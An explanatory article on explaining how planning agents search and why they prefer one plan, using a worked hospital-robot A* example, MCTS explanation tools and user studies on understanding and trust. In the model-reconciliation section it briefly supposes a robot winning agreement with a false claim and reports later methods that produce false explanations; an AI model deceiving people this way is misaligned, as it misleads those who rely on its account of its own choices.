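# Explaining How a Planning Agent Searched and Why It Preferred Its Plan

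## What does a planning agent do before it acts?

A planning agent is a computer system that works out a sequence of actions towards a goal, either before it acts or while it acts. Delivery robots, logistics systems, some video games and some spacecraft contain planners. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) dates the field to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot called Shakey some autonomy. The Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey's planner, STRIPS, in 1971. STRIPS chose among actions such as moving to another location or pushing an object out of a doorway.

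People who work alongside a planner or are affected by its plans may want to know how it found its plan. A process explanation tells them what the planner examined, in what order, what it discarded and why it stopped. They may also want to know why the plan ranked above the alternatives, which calls for a preference explanation that refers to goals, costs or values.

### States, actions and plans

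A planner works on a model of its task. A state describes the situation in that model at one moment, an action turns one state into another, and a goal is a condition that the final state must meet. Aiello and Georgievski use the example of a person at home. Each state records whether the person is inside, whether they have the keys and whether the door is locked. These three yes-or-no facts give 2³ = 8 possible states. The person starts inside, without the keys and with the door locked, and the goal is to be outside with the keys.

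Most actions are possible only in some states. An agent can't open a locked door without the keys, so "get keys, open door, leave" works, but the same three actions in another order do not. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is possible when its turn comes and the last one reaches the goal. Formally, the model consists of a set of states S, an initial state s₀, a set of goal states, a set of actions A and a transition function δ, where δ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s. A plan a₁, …, aₙ is a path from s₀ to a goal state. Most tasks allow many such paths, and each one that the planner could choose is a candidate plan.

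This is the simplest form of the problem, called classical planning. It assumes that the planner knows the current state fully, that every action has exactly one outcome and that nothing else changes the world. These assumptions may not hold in a real building, so an agent may have to revise its plan halfway. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that such agents usually decide and execute in separate stages. They also contrast planning with one-off decisions, such as labelling an image. In a plan, the reason for one step often lies several steps later. For example, the agent fetches the keys only because it will need them for the door.

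### Costs and the hospital robot

Planners usually attach a cost to each action. *Return to Tradition* (2024) defines the cost of a plan as the sum of its action costs, c(π) = c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ), and defines a plan as optimal if no other plan has a lower cost. If only travel time matters, the costs are in minutes. Often several things matter, and the planner needs a cost function that turns the features of a plan into one number. A common choice is a weighted sum, in which each weight expresses how much one concern counts relative to the others.

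Take a hospital robot that carries supplies from a store, S, to a ward, W. It can go through the lobby (L), along a back corridor (C) or across the garden (G). Its cost function is

cost = minutes + 2 × disturbances to patients,

so disturbing one patient counts as much as two extra minutes of travel.

| Route | First leg | Second leg | Total minutes | Total disturbances | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
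| Lobby | S to L: 2 min, 1 disturbance | L to W: 2 min, 2 disturbances | 4 | 3 | 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 |
| Corridor | S to C: 3 min, 0 disturbances | C to W: 3 min, 1 disturbance | 6 | 1 | 6 + 2 × 1 = 8 |
| Garden | S to G: 5 min, 0 disturbances | G to W: 4 min, 0 disturbances | 9 | 0 | 9 + 2 × 0 = 9 |

The states here are the five places the robot can be, the actions are the six legs, and the candidate plans are the three routes. The robot takes the corridor because it has the lowest total.

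The numbers are invented, but the set-up is close to published work. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, studied a robot that crosses a building and weighs travel time against collisions and against intrusiveness, meaning how far it drives through private or semi-private areas. *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning* (2024) describes a neural network that adds a social term to a robot's ordinary cost map, based on where people are and what they are doing. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) reports feedback on its navigation system collected from staff at the Sant'Andrea Hospital.

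Time can be measured in minutes, but disturbance has no standard unit. Sukkerd and colleagues observe that the same is true of intrusiveness, so a designer has to define degrees of it and assign a penalty to each. The 2 in the robot's cost function is such a judgement, and somebody at the hospital might reasonably have preferred another number.

### Search and heuristics

Anyone can add up three routes by hand, but larger tasks have too many options for that. Aiello and Georgievski give the example of a freight company with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. The single action "load this container onto this truck at this place" has 250 × 250 × 720 = 45 million versions.

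A planner therefore searches. It starts at the initial state, identifies the actions possible there, and generates the states they lead to. It then picks one of those states and repeats the step, so that partial plans (such as "go from S to L") grow into complete ones. How well a search works depends largely on how the planner chooses which state to examine next.

A heuristic guides that choice. It is a function h(s) that estimates the lowest cost of reaching the goal from state s. For the hospital robot, a simple heuristic could count the remaining minutes and ignore the patients. At the lobby it would give 2, whereas the true remaining cost is 2 + 2 × 2 = 6. The estimate is poor, but it doesn't exceed the true cost. A heuristic that never overestimates is called "admissible", and *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) explains that an admissible heuristic guarantees an optimal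 plan with certain search algorithms.

The cost function determines which complete plan is best, while the heuristic only affects which parts of the problem the planner looks at and how soon. They are easy to confuse because both produce numbers in the same units. Two planners with the same cost function but different heuristics can search quite differently and still find the same route.

### Explanations and foils

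*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. People usually want only the one or two causes of an event that matter to them, and which causes matter depends on what they expected to happen instead. This expected alternative is called the foil, and a contrastive explanation compares what happened with the foil.

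Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "Because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed. It fails if the questioner wants to know why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot is an equally good reason to do that. The question is worded the same way in both cases, so the person answering has to work out the foil from context.

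Many philosophers think every why-question has a foil, but others disagree. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some people ask why out of curiosity and want an unbroken chain of causes, while contrastive questions typically follow a surprise.

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes foils in planning by how much the questioner specifies. "Why not that plan?" specifies a single alternative. "Why does the plan not include this action?" covers every plan that includes the action. "Why this plan?" compares the chosen plan with all others. In the paper's account, an explanation succeeds when the listener can verify either that the planner could not have produced the foil or that the foil is no better than the chosen plan.

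### Felt and tested understanding

Researchers can test people's understanding of an agent by setting them a task, usually predicting what the agent will do. They can also measure felt understanding by asking people whether they understand the agent. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, recommended both approaches for agents that plan. They suggested having people rate how clear the agent's answers are and checking whether people can predict its behaviour in new situations.

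The results can differ a great deal. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A heatmap marked the stretch of each curve that supposedly determined the AI's decision. The researchers set the explanation's faithfulness, meaning its overlap with what had really produced the decision, at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new curves, where guessing would score 50%.

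In the 55% group, participants averaged 52.5%, so most had learned almost nothing, but 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the group with fully faithful heatmaps, the average was 69%, and 59% agreed. Averaged over the four groups, no self-rating had a correlation with accuracy above 0.24. Because the task was classification, these results are evidence only about the measures, not about planners.

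Prediction also has weaknesses as a test of understanding. Of the 23 people in the fully faithful group who got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, only 12 could name the rule that the AI used. The others may have understood the AI in a way they could not put into words, or may have learned to read the heatmap without learning much about the AI.

Sukkerd and colleagues found similar evidence in a planning task. They gave participants a set of priorities, expressed as dollars per unit of time, collision risk and intrusiveness, and asked whether a robot's proposed route was the best one by those priorities and how confident they were in their answer. When the robot had planned with different priorities from theirs, the odds of a correct verdict were only 0.36 times as high as when the priorities matched. Participants were practically as confident in these cases, even though this was when they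 most needed to notice a problem.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that people rate their understanding lower after a test in which they have to apply it. Psychologists call the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

### Reported and calibrated trust

Trust raises a similar problem. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, such as letting the robot proceed. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. In their example, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Too little trust is distrust,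 as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

A questionnaire measures only reported trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue that researchers have confused trust with reliance by using one word for both. They cite two experiments that set out to measure trust. One counted how often people followed a machine's prediction, and explanations increased that number. The other used a survey scale, and explanations made no difference to the scores. These results need not conflict, because people also decide whether to rely on a machine for reasons unrelated to trust, including workload and confidence in their own ability. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, found several studies in which questionnaire answers did not match behaviour.

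People's reported trust in a robot can be only loosely related to how well they understand it when tested. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 210 people watched short videos of a four-legged robot and predicted what it would do next. When the robot gave no signal, about 14% of answers were correct, roughly what guessing among the six options would achieve. Yet participants rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7 and their trust that the robot would move safely at about 4.5. On-screen text announcing the next move raised accuracy to about 88%, but trust rose only to a little above 5, and the differences in trust between conditions were not statistically significant. Leaning and other body movements raised accuracy to 44%, while confidence fell to 4.2. The experiment did not vary how safe the robot was, so the results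 don't show whether a trust rating of 4.5 was too high or too low.

To find that out, researchers have to vary how well the system performs. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the typical test as changing the tool's trustworthiness and measuring whether people's reliance changes with it. The underlying definition requires that the system's trustworthiness *cause* the trust, so a match between the two is not enough. A nurse who trusts every machine would not meet this definition even with a good robot, because the nurse's trust doesn't depend on how good the robot is. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) defines the aim in terms of behaviour, as the ability to tell sound output from flawed output and act on the difference. In the hospital, researchers could have the robot propose a bad route on some trips and see whether staff overrule it only on those trips.

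A bystander near the store sees the robot start an ordinary trip by going down the corridor, although the lobby would be quicker. She might ask it, "How did you find this route?" or "Why is it better than the lobby?"

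## How does explaining the search differ from explaining the ranking?

The bystander's question "How did you find this route?" calls for a process explanation. If the robot uses A*, a common search method, it might answer, "The planner looked beyond the lobby first and then beyond the corridor. It found a route of cost 10 through the lobby and one of cost 8 along the corridor. It stopped because any route across the garden would cost at least 9." The question "Why is it better than the lobby?" calls for a preference explanation, such as "Going through the lobby is two minutes quicker but causes two more disturbances, and the hospital counts each disturbance as two minutes."

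A process explanation is a claim about one run of a program, so anyone who wants to check it needs a record of that run. A preference explanation is a claim about two candidate plans and a cost function. If π is the chosen plan and π′ is the foil, the claim is that c(π) < c(π′), together with the features of the two plans that account for the gap. For the hospital robot the gap is

c(π′) − c(π) = (minutes′ − minutes) + 2 × (disturbances′ − disturbances).

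With the lobby as the foil and the corridor as the chosen route, this comes to (4 − 6) + 2 × (3 − 1) = 2. Anyone who has the travel times, the disturbances and the weight of 2 can calculate this without knowing anything about the search. Chakraborti and colleagues make the general point that, given a model of the task, people can evaluate a plan's properties independently of the method that produced it.

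An explanation of a preference doesn't need numbers. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) imagines someone who speeds, runs red lights and drives on the sidewalk to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver later explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger, so getting there quickly mattered more than obeying traffic laws or being polite to others on the road. He ranks one value above others without describing how he worked out the route.

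### Changing one without the other

If the two kinds of explanation are about different things, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. The robot's task is small enough to check this by hand.

A* keeps a list of the places it could examine next, where examining a place means working out where the robot can go from there. For each place on the list, it adds the cost of getting there to the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. It then examines the place with the lowest sum, and it stops when that place is the ward. The robot's heuristic counts only the remaining minutes, so the sums are 4 + 2 = 6 for the lobby, 3 + 3 = 6 for the corridor and 5 + 4 = 9 for the garden. If ties go to the place with fewer minutes left, the planner examines the lobby first and then the corridor, from which it can reach the ward at a cost of 8. Since 8 is less than 9, the search ends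 before the planner examines the garden.

Uniform-cost search works the same way but has no heuristic, so it examines places in order of the cost so far, which is 3 for the corridor, 4 for the lobby and 5 for the garden. All three are below 8, so the planner examines all three places before it stops. A process explanation now has to include the garden and put the corridor first, but the ranking of the routes doesn't change.

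With A* again, lowering the weight on disturbances from 2 to 1.5 reduces the lobby's sum to 5.5 and leaves the other two sums unchanged, so the planner examines the same places in the same order as before. But the lobby route now costs 4 + 1.5 × 3 = 8.5, less than the garden's 9. The table includes two more changes of weight.

| Search method | Weight on disturbances | Places examined after the store | Ranking of the routes |
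|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 2 | lobby, corridor | corridor 8, garden 9, lobby 10 |
| Uniform-cost | 2 | corridor, lobby, garden | corridor 8, garden 9, lobby 10 |
| A* | 1.5 | lobby, corridor | corridor 7.5, lobby 8.5, garden 9 |
| A* | 2.5 | corridor, lobby | corridor 8.5, garden 9, lobby 11.5 |
| A* | 4 | corridor, lobby, garden | garden 9, corridor 10, lobby 16 |

A* compares sums that include the cost so far, so changing the cost function can change its search as well as the ranking, as the last two rows show. At a weight of 2.5, the planner turns to the corridor before the lobby, but the ranking of the routes stays the same. At a weight of 4, the search and the ranking both change, and the robot crosses the garden. Editing the cost function can therefore make an old process explanation wrong. Changing the search method, however, doesn't change the ranking.

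Because of this overlap, a faithful process explanation of A* will often include costs, as the robot's answer did, to explain why the planner looked somewhere or stopped looking. People can easily mistake these numbers for a ranking. With a weight of 2, the lobby and the corridor both had a sum of 6 when the planner chose between them, and a bystander who saw only those sums would think the two routes equally good, even though the complete routes cost 10 and 8. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) argue that heuristic values do not explain why a planner passed over an alternative unless someone translates them into a form more informative to the user. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) also describes them as not very helpful.

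Under A*, the planner never built the garden route, so it never fully compared that route with the corridor. It had only a cost estimate of 9, which happened to be exact because the garden route disturbs nobody. If a patient had been near the garden's far door, the true cost would have been 11, but the estimate would still have been 9. "The garden costs 11" would then correctly describe the ranking, but the planner could not have used that fact in its search. A faithful explanation of the search would be that the garden could not have cost less than 9.

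### A planner that ranks nothing

Some planners stop at the first plan that reaches the goal. Suppose the robot tries the exits from the store in the order a technician typed them, starting with the lobby, and takes the first complete route it finds. It will go through the lobby, which is the worst of the three routes by the hospital's cost function. If someone asks why it prefers the lobby, only a process explanation is available, which is that the lobby came first in the list and led to the ward. The lobby is also the quickest route, but the robot didn't choose it for that reason.

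Langley argues that even when nobody can interpret an agent's decision procedure, an explanation must give genuine insight into why the agent acted, and a plausible rationalisation is not enough. By his standard, the robot in this example has no preference to explain.

Fox and colleagues discuss a less extreme case, in which the planner optimised one measure and the user cares about another. They report that several planners for complex tasks can minimise a plan's total duration, but almost none can minimise other measures, such as total cost. A user may still want to know whether the plan is cheaper than one of her own. They propose running both plans through a validator, a program that checks plans and can score them by whichever measure the user specifies.

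The scores would help her decide whether to accept the plan, but they would not explain the planner's choice, because the planner did not use cost to make it. If her own plan is cheaper, Fox and colleagues consider it valid to reply that the planner used a different measure, provided that its plan is better by that measure. "Yours is cheaper, but this one finishes an hour sooner, and the planner was minimising time" is a faithful preference explanation. The robot with the typed list could not reply this way. Scoring its route would only show that the corridor was better and give a good reason to change the planner.

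### From expert systems to planning agents

The earliest explanation programs described the reasoning process of expert systems, which drew conclusions by applying rules supplied by specialists. In *Explaining reasoning*, a review of the field, Southwick (1991) traces the approach to a medical system called MYCIN. At first MYCIN could only print an English translation of the rule it was considering, to help with debugging. Its developers decided this wasn't enough and made it record the rules it used.

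MYCIN's WHY command displayed the chain of rules that had led the system to ask a question, and its HOW command displayed the steps behind a conclusion. Both commands produced process explanations, so a user who asks "why" does not necessarily want a preference explanation.

Southwick lists several problems with these traces. They gave novices and the system's designer the same answer, and they included rules that existed only for book-keeping or efficiency. Most importantly, they could not justify the rules. One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under seven. A trace could show that the program had applied this rule, but not that tetracycline discolours young children's teeth, because nobody had put that fact into the program. William Clancey ran into this problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules for teaching.

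Clancey's reworked version, NEOMYCIN, contained an explicit description of its own strategy. If a user asked why it mattered whether a patient had recently been in hospital, NEOMYCIN could reply that it was rounding out the diagnostic information by looking into the patient's medical history. This is still a process explanation, but it describes the search at a higher level than a list of rules does.

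The fact about teeth is what Southwick calls a deep explanation, one that gives the underlying reasons for a conclusion. It is closer to a preference explanation because it identifies a bad outcome of one of the options. Southwick judges an explanation by whether the user can act on the conclusion or refute it. A doctor who knows about the teeth, and not just the rule, can weigh that harm against the illness and decide that a very sick six-year-old should have the drug anyway.

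But many deep explanations don't involve preferences. In Southwick's car-repair example, a clogged fuel filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor and the engine dies. The system has to diagnose the fault, and there is usually a right answer. A planner often has several plans that would all work, so ranking comes up much more often.

In 2017, Langley and colleagues proposed that planning agents explain both the search and the ranking. An agent would state the alternatives it considered, why it selected one and what it expected from each. To do this, it would need an "episodic memory", a stored record of the states, actions and values it considered while planning. Langley and colleagues compare this record to the think-aloud protocols that the psychologists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon collected from people solving problems.

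The record should include the agent's reasons, whether they concerned individual steps or entire paths. A reason for examining one step before another belongs to the search, while a reason for favouring an entire path usually belongs to the ranking. Langley and colleagues treat giving both kinds of reason as part of a single ability, which they call explainable agency.

Langley's 2019 paper pays more attention to the ranking. He discusses two earlier agents for military missions that recorded their decisions, gave reasons on request and answered questions about what they would have done in other circumstances. He criticizes them for linking actions to objectives without stating why some activities were preferable to others. He also contrasts two ways of telling an agent what to pursue. Goals give a chain of actions an end point, while numeric evaluation functions, such as the robot's cost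 function, show how a plan handles trade-offs. In his example, a self-driving car explains that its route had few traffic lights and stop signs but was still reasonably short.

In the same year, Langley presented "Varieties of Explainable Agency" at a workshop on explainable planning in Berkeley (International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling [ICAPS], 2019). Chakraborti and colleagues cite the paper to support the view that an explanation should suit the person who receives it. They add that the paper does not explicitly distinguish between people who write a planner's model of the task and people who develop its algorithm.

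### Algorithm, model, plan and environment

Chakraborti and colleagues sort explanations by what they refer to. Algorithm-based explanations describe the steps of the planning algorithm, model-based explanations refer to the description of the task, and plan-based explanations describe features of the plan. The algorithm-based and model-based categories don't match the distinction between process and preference.

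A picture of the search tree is algorithm-based and clearly a process explanation. The survey also classes saliency maps as algorithm-based. These highlight the parts of an input, such as the screen of an Atari game, that most affect what a trained agent does. But training gives such an agent a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, so it may act without searching, and then the map has no search to explain.

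Model-based explanations cover more than preferences. They can compare a plan with a foil, explain why an action is necessary or why no plan exists, or correct the listener's beliefs about the task. Plan-based explanations include a robot's spoken summary of the path it took. The summary describes what the robot did, which people may need to know before they can ask anything else, but not how the planner found the path or why the path was better than another.

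Reward decomposition splits the total value that an agent assigns to an action into parts that people can understand, much as the robot's costs divide into minutes and disturbances. It is a preference explanation because it shows why the agent favours one action over another. The survey by Chakraborti and colleagues lists it as both algorithm-based and model-based.

Baier and colleagues say an explanation can be about three things: the sequence of decisions and the factors that led to it, how the algorithm works, or the agent's model of its environment. Process explanations are about how the algorithm works. Explanations of how a learning agent explores during training and works out which actions contributed to a success also fall into this category, but they describe learning rather than a search for a plan.

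Preference explanations fall under two of the headings. Baier and colleagues place an agent's goals, and comparisons with other sequences of decisions, under the decision sequence. They place rewards under the environment when a reinforcement-learning task takes the form of a Markov decision problem, a standard model of step-by-step choices with uncertain results. The bystander needs two statements to follow the robot's answer. If the same scheme applied to the robot, "the corridor beats the lobby by 2" would be about the decision sequence, and "a disturbance counts as two minutes" would be about the environment.

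The two schemes are useful for sorting research by which part of a system a technique deals with. The distinction between process and preference concerns what the listener wants to know and what evidence would prove the answer wrong. A log of the search could refute a process explanation, while refuting a claim about the ranking requires only the model and the cost function.

### Explanations of neither kind

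Some good answers to "Why did you do that?" concern neither the search nor the ranking. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It does this so that the network can meet high demand without overheating during the evening peak, when the load is too heavy for operators to reconfigure the flows.

Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation a causal link chain. It traces how an action makes later ones possible, all the way to the goal. It does not show how the planner found the action, and it does not compare costs. Bad plans have causal links too. For example, entering the lobby helps the robot reach the ward just as entering the corridor does.

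Showing that an action is necessary isn't a preference explanation, even though it can be seen as a comparison with a foil, a plan that leaves the action out. That foil never reaches the goal, so it was not a candidate plan and the planner had nothing to rank. Showing that the foil is impossible still answers the questioner.

A question's wording may not show which answer is appropriate. Fox and colleagues suggest that in a long plan, someone who asks about an action may not see which later step it supports. In a short plan, the purpose of each step is usually obvious, so the person more likely means "I would have done something else."

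When no plan exists, there is also nothing to rank. If someone has locked all three doors to the ward, the robot can't get there by any route. The survey describes a technique that looks for an "excuse", a change to the task that would make it solvable, such as unlocking the corridor door. A process explanation is possible in principle, because the planner could report that it tried everything. This is easy with three doors, but Fox and colleagues warn that in larger tasks it is extremely challenging to turn an exhaustive search into a short and transparent argument.

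Finally, the questioner may be wrong about the task. Suppose the bystander believes the lobby is empty at this hour. She would then put the cost of the lobby route at 4 and the corridor route at 8, so the robot would seem to have made a mistake. She needs to know that there are patients in the lobby. A record of the search wouldn't change her mind, and neither would hearing that each disturbance counts as two minutes.

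Researchers call this kind of correction model reconciliation. *Towards understanding user preferences for explanation types* (2019) describes it as bringing a person's possibly faulty model of the task closer to the agent's own, until the plan is the best possible in both. In the original method, the agent looks for the smallest correction that achieves this. If the bystander also thinks that the garden route takes 12 minutes instead of 9, the robot can leave that error alone, because once she knows about the patients in the lobby, her costs are 10 for the lobby, 8 for the corridor and 12 for the garden, and the corridor has the lowest cost.

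Her agreement doesn't guarantee the explanation was true. The robot could have persuaded her just as well by saying the lobby was closed for cleaning. The original method rules this out by requiring every correction to be consistent with the agent's own model, but Chakraborti and colleagues describe later work that relaxes the requirement and produces false explanations.

A correction can also explain a preference if the mistake concerns priorities. Suppose another bystander knows where the patients are but believes that the hospital counts a disturbance as half a minute. She would expect the robot to take the lobby, because its total would be 5.5, lower than the corridor's 6.5. Telling her that a disturbance counts as two minutes corrects her model and explains why the corridor ranks higher.

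## How can a planner explain its search?

A planner that has to explain its search must keep a record while it runs, because the search discards some of the information an explanation would need. For example, A* may find a route to the ward through the lobby and then find a better one. It needs only the better route to continue, so a typical program overwrites the first. If someone later asks about the lobby route, the program has no record of it.

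A complete record lists the places the planner examined, in order, with the costs and estimates it had at the time. It also includes the options the planner discarded and why, the options still on its list at the end, and the condition that made it stop. The record also needs the tie-breaking rule to explain why the robot's planner examined the lobby before the corridor.

### The robot's trace

For each place n, A* computes f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the cost of the best path found so far and h(n) is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. The table shows the robot's search with a weight of 2. As before, h estimates the remaining minutes, and ties go to the smaller h.

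| Step | Place examined | What the planner finds | List afterwards, with f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store (S) | L: 4 + 2 = 6; C: 3 + 3 = 6; G: 5 + 4 = 9 | L 6, C 6, G 9 |
| 2 | Lobby (L) | a route to W at cost 10 | C 6, G 9, W 10 |
| 3 | Corridor (C) | a route to W at cost 8, which replaces the 10 | W 8, G 9 |
| 4 | Ward (W) | the goal, so the search stops | G 9 |

After step 2 the planner has a complete plan, but it can't stop yet. The corridor's f is 6 and the garden's is 9, and because h never overestimates, either could still lead to a route with a total below 10.

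The planner rejected the lobby route because it had worked out that route's full cost and found a cheaper one. It rejected the garden without examining it, because no garden route could cost less than 9. An explanation that the planner compared all three routes and took the cheapest would therefore be false, though short and easy to follow.

For a developer, who would say "expanded" instead of "examined", the trace could become:

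"I expanded S, L and C, in that order. L and C both had f = 6, so I broke the tie by expanding L first, since it had the lower h (2 against 3). Expanding L gave a path to W with g = 10, and expanding C gave a better one with g = 8. I stopped when I took W off the open list at f = 8, leaving G unexpanded at f = 9."

A developer could see from this that examining the lobby was wasted work. If h also counted the disturbances ahead, the lobby's f would be 4 + 6 = 10 and the corridor's would be 3 + 5 = 8. The planner would then go through the corridor to the ward without examining the lobby. That saves one step here, but in a task with millions of states, a better heuristic can determine whether the planner finishes in time.

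A nurse could get a shorter version:

"The planner worked out the lobby and corridor routes, and the corridor was better. It skipped the garden because that route couldn't have been better than the corridor."

This leaves out the order, the tie and all the numbers, but keeps the fact that the planner skipped the garden, which the nurse may be able to use. For example, if the hospital has just opened a shortcut through it, she will realise that the planner's information is out of date.

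The nurse's version is still a process explanation, although it describes corridors rather than nodes. Baier and Kaisers (2020) similarly argue in *Explainable Search* that both process and preference explanations can describe either the program's internal workings or what those workings represent in the task. In chess, for example, a process explanation can describe captures and exchanges.

### Drawing the search tree

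The robot's trace fits in four rows, but a real search may involve thousands of states or more. Drawing a long trace is one way to make it readable.

*WEB PLANNER* (Magnaguagno, Pereira and colleagues, 2017) describes an online tool that draws each state the planner reached as a point and each action as a line between two points. Colours show the heuristic's estimate of the distance to the goal, from blue for far to red for near. Users can hover over a point to see the facts true in that state. If the planner found a path to the goal, the tool highlights it.

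The colours can show how well a heuristic suits a task. In a delivery task, they change steadily from blue to red as the search approaches the goal. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, they fluctuate because the player repeatedly has to build partial towers and take them apart. In another task, the planner achieves all parts of the goal at the same moment, so the tree stays mostly blue until the goal appears in red, and the heuristic gives the search little guidance.

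The tool also draws searches that failed. This is useful because most planners report only that they found no plan, and the cause may be a mistake in the task description. Four students on a planning course tried the tool and filled in a survey. That is too few people to establish much, but one of them had used the pictures to discover that some actions lacked preconditions, the facts that must hold before an action is possible.

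Some planners search through partial plans instead of states. Ulm University's *PANDA plan space visualizer* reads the PANDA planner's search from a saved file. Selecting a point displays a partial plan, the changes that led to it and the flaws that each change repaired. Both tools are for people who build or debug planners and their models. Baier and colleagues still describe visualisations of the decision-making process as rare.

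### Explaining Monte Carlo tree search

Much recent work concerns Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method used to play games and plan public transport. MCTS builds a tree of possible futures. In each round, the program follows the tree down from the current situation, adds a new state, simulates what might happen from there (often with random moves) and updates the average result of every action on the path it followed.

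To decide which action to follow, a common version of MCTS picks the one with the highest value of

average result + c × √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of times the program has visited the current state, n is the number of times it has tried this action there, and c is a constant. The square root is large for actions that the program has rarely tried, so they get another chance. When time runs out, the program typically chooses the action it has tried most often.

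The resulting tree is lopsided, with thousands of simulations under some actions and a handful under others. *Towards Explainable MCTS* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020) argues that a full explanation must therefore include the search. Two runs of the same program on the same problem can build different trees and reach different decisions, so a description of the problem alone cannot fully explain either decision.

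They propose two operations for turning a tree into an explanation. "Tree simplification" selects the few futures most relevant to the question, and "subtree summarization" condenses everything below them. Their Connect Four tool shows the most likely line of play and a few alternatives. It then summarises the simulations by how often they reached events that players care about, such as a particular row of four discs. It compares moves using the statistical uncertainty of their averages, so it can label one move "definitely worse" and another "probably worse".

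The program could also explain that it explored one move thoroughly and a second only briefly because the second seemed less promising, so its assessment of the second move is less certain. Baier and Kaisers give this as an example of a higher-level alternative to walking people through every step. The player also learns where to question the recommendation.

MCTS may neglect a good move because the move's first few simulations happened to go badly, so the player can then use the "think about" command to make the program search a chosen move further. Afterwards the program reports whether its recommendation has changed. Baier and Kaisers had not yet tested any of this on users.

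*Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that can play over 1,400 games and generates explanations from templates. In one game of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, the program chose a move with an estimated 54.04% chance of winning, although another move's estimate was 0.02 percentage points higher. The generated explanation was that the program had tried the other move less often, which the win estimates alone don't show.

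In a more extreme example from the board game Gomoku, the chosen move had an estimated 54.91% chance of winning, but 95 other moves had higher estimates, the highest being 100%. The program also used a second score for each move, based on the results of simulations in which someone played that move later. According to the explanation, the program chose the move because of that second score.

But the same explanation lists 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins while describing the position as balanced. The program ran 4,671 simulations and spent 1,111 of them on the chosen move, which leaves an average of about 16 for each of the others. Many of the "highly likely wins" had probably won a few simulations by luck. The explanation would have been less misleading if it had included how often the program tried each one.

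### Asking the tree questions

A dispatcher who assigns passengers to minibuses is unlikely to want to explore a tree. An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, let dispatchers fill in a question template instead, such as "Why wasn't the passenger assigned to this other vehicle?" Their program translates the question into computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures. For example,

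AG (estimated drop-off ≤ requested drop-off + allowance)

means that on all branches (A) and at every point along them (G), the passenger arrives within the allowed time. The program checks the formula against the states in the search tree, records where it fails and by how many minutes, and puts the results into a text template. One answer explains that the search simulated about 150 futures, that the vehicle misses the requested time in about 10% of cases, and that the delay is then 19 to 27 minutes because the vehicle has about four other stops to make first.

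Only the number of simulated futures describes the search. The delays are predicted consequences of the plan, and comparing the delays of two vehicles would support a preference explanation. The evidence for both kinds of explanation comes from the search tree. But MCTS visits promising futures more often, so the share of late arrivals in the tree may differ from the passenger's real chance of being late.

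If the dispatcher asks about a vehicle that the search neglected, the program runs more simulations from that branch before answering. An and colleagues asked 82 people to rate these written explanations against a map and a picture of the search tree. They rated the text higher than both for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging reliability. They found the tree picture harder to understand than the map, even though about 60% had at least basic knowledge of MCTS. The study did not test what people had understood.

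Templates restrict what people can ask. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses language models to interpret freely worded questions. A language model sorts each question about a particular decision into one of 26 types and writes the logic formula. A conventional program then checks the formula against the tree, and a language model words the answer. The researchers wrote 620 questions with reference answers and scored the generated answers with FactCC, an automatic measure of factual consistency. On a single attempt, the framework raised Llama 3.1's score from 26% to 68% and GPT-4o's from 42% to 72%. Even with the framework, these scores are too low for a dispatcher to rely on the answers without checking them.

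Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, drop the logic formulas because experts have to redesign them whenever the task changes. Instead, a language model identifies the part of the tree that a question refers to. If the tree contains too little evidence, the planner extends it from that point. The language model then writes an answer from the tree's statistics, so it is describing a search that another program recorded rather than giving reasons for its own choice.

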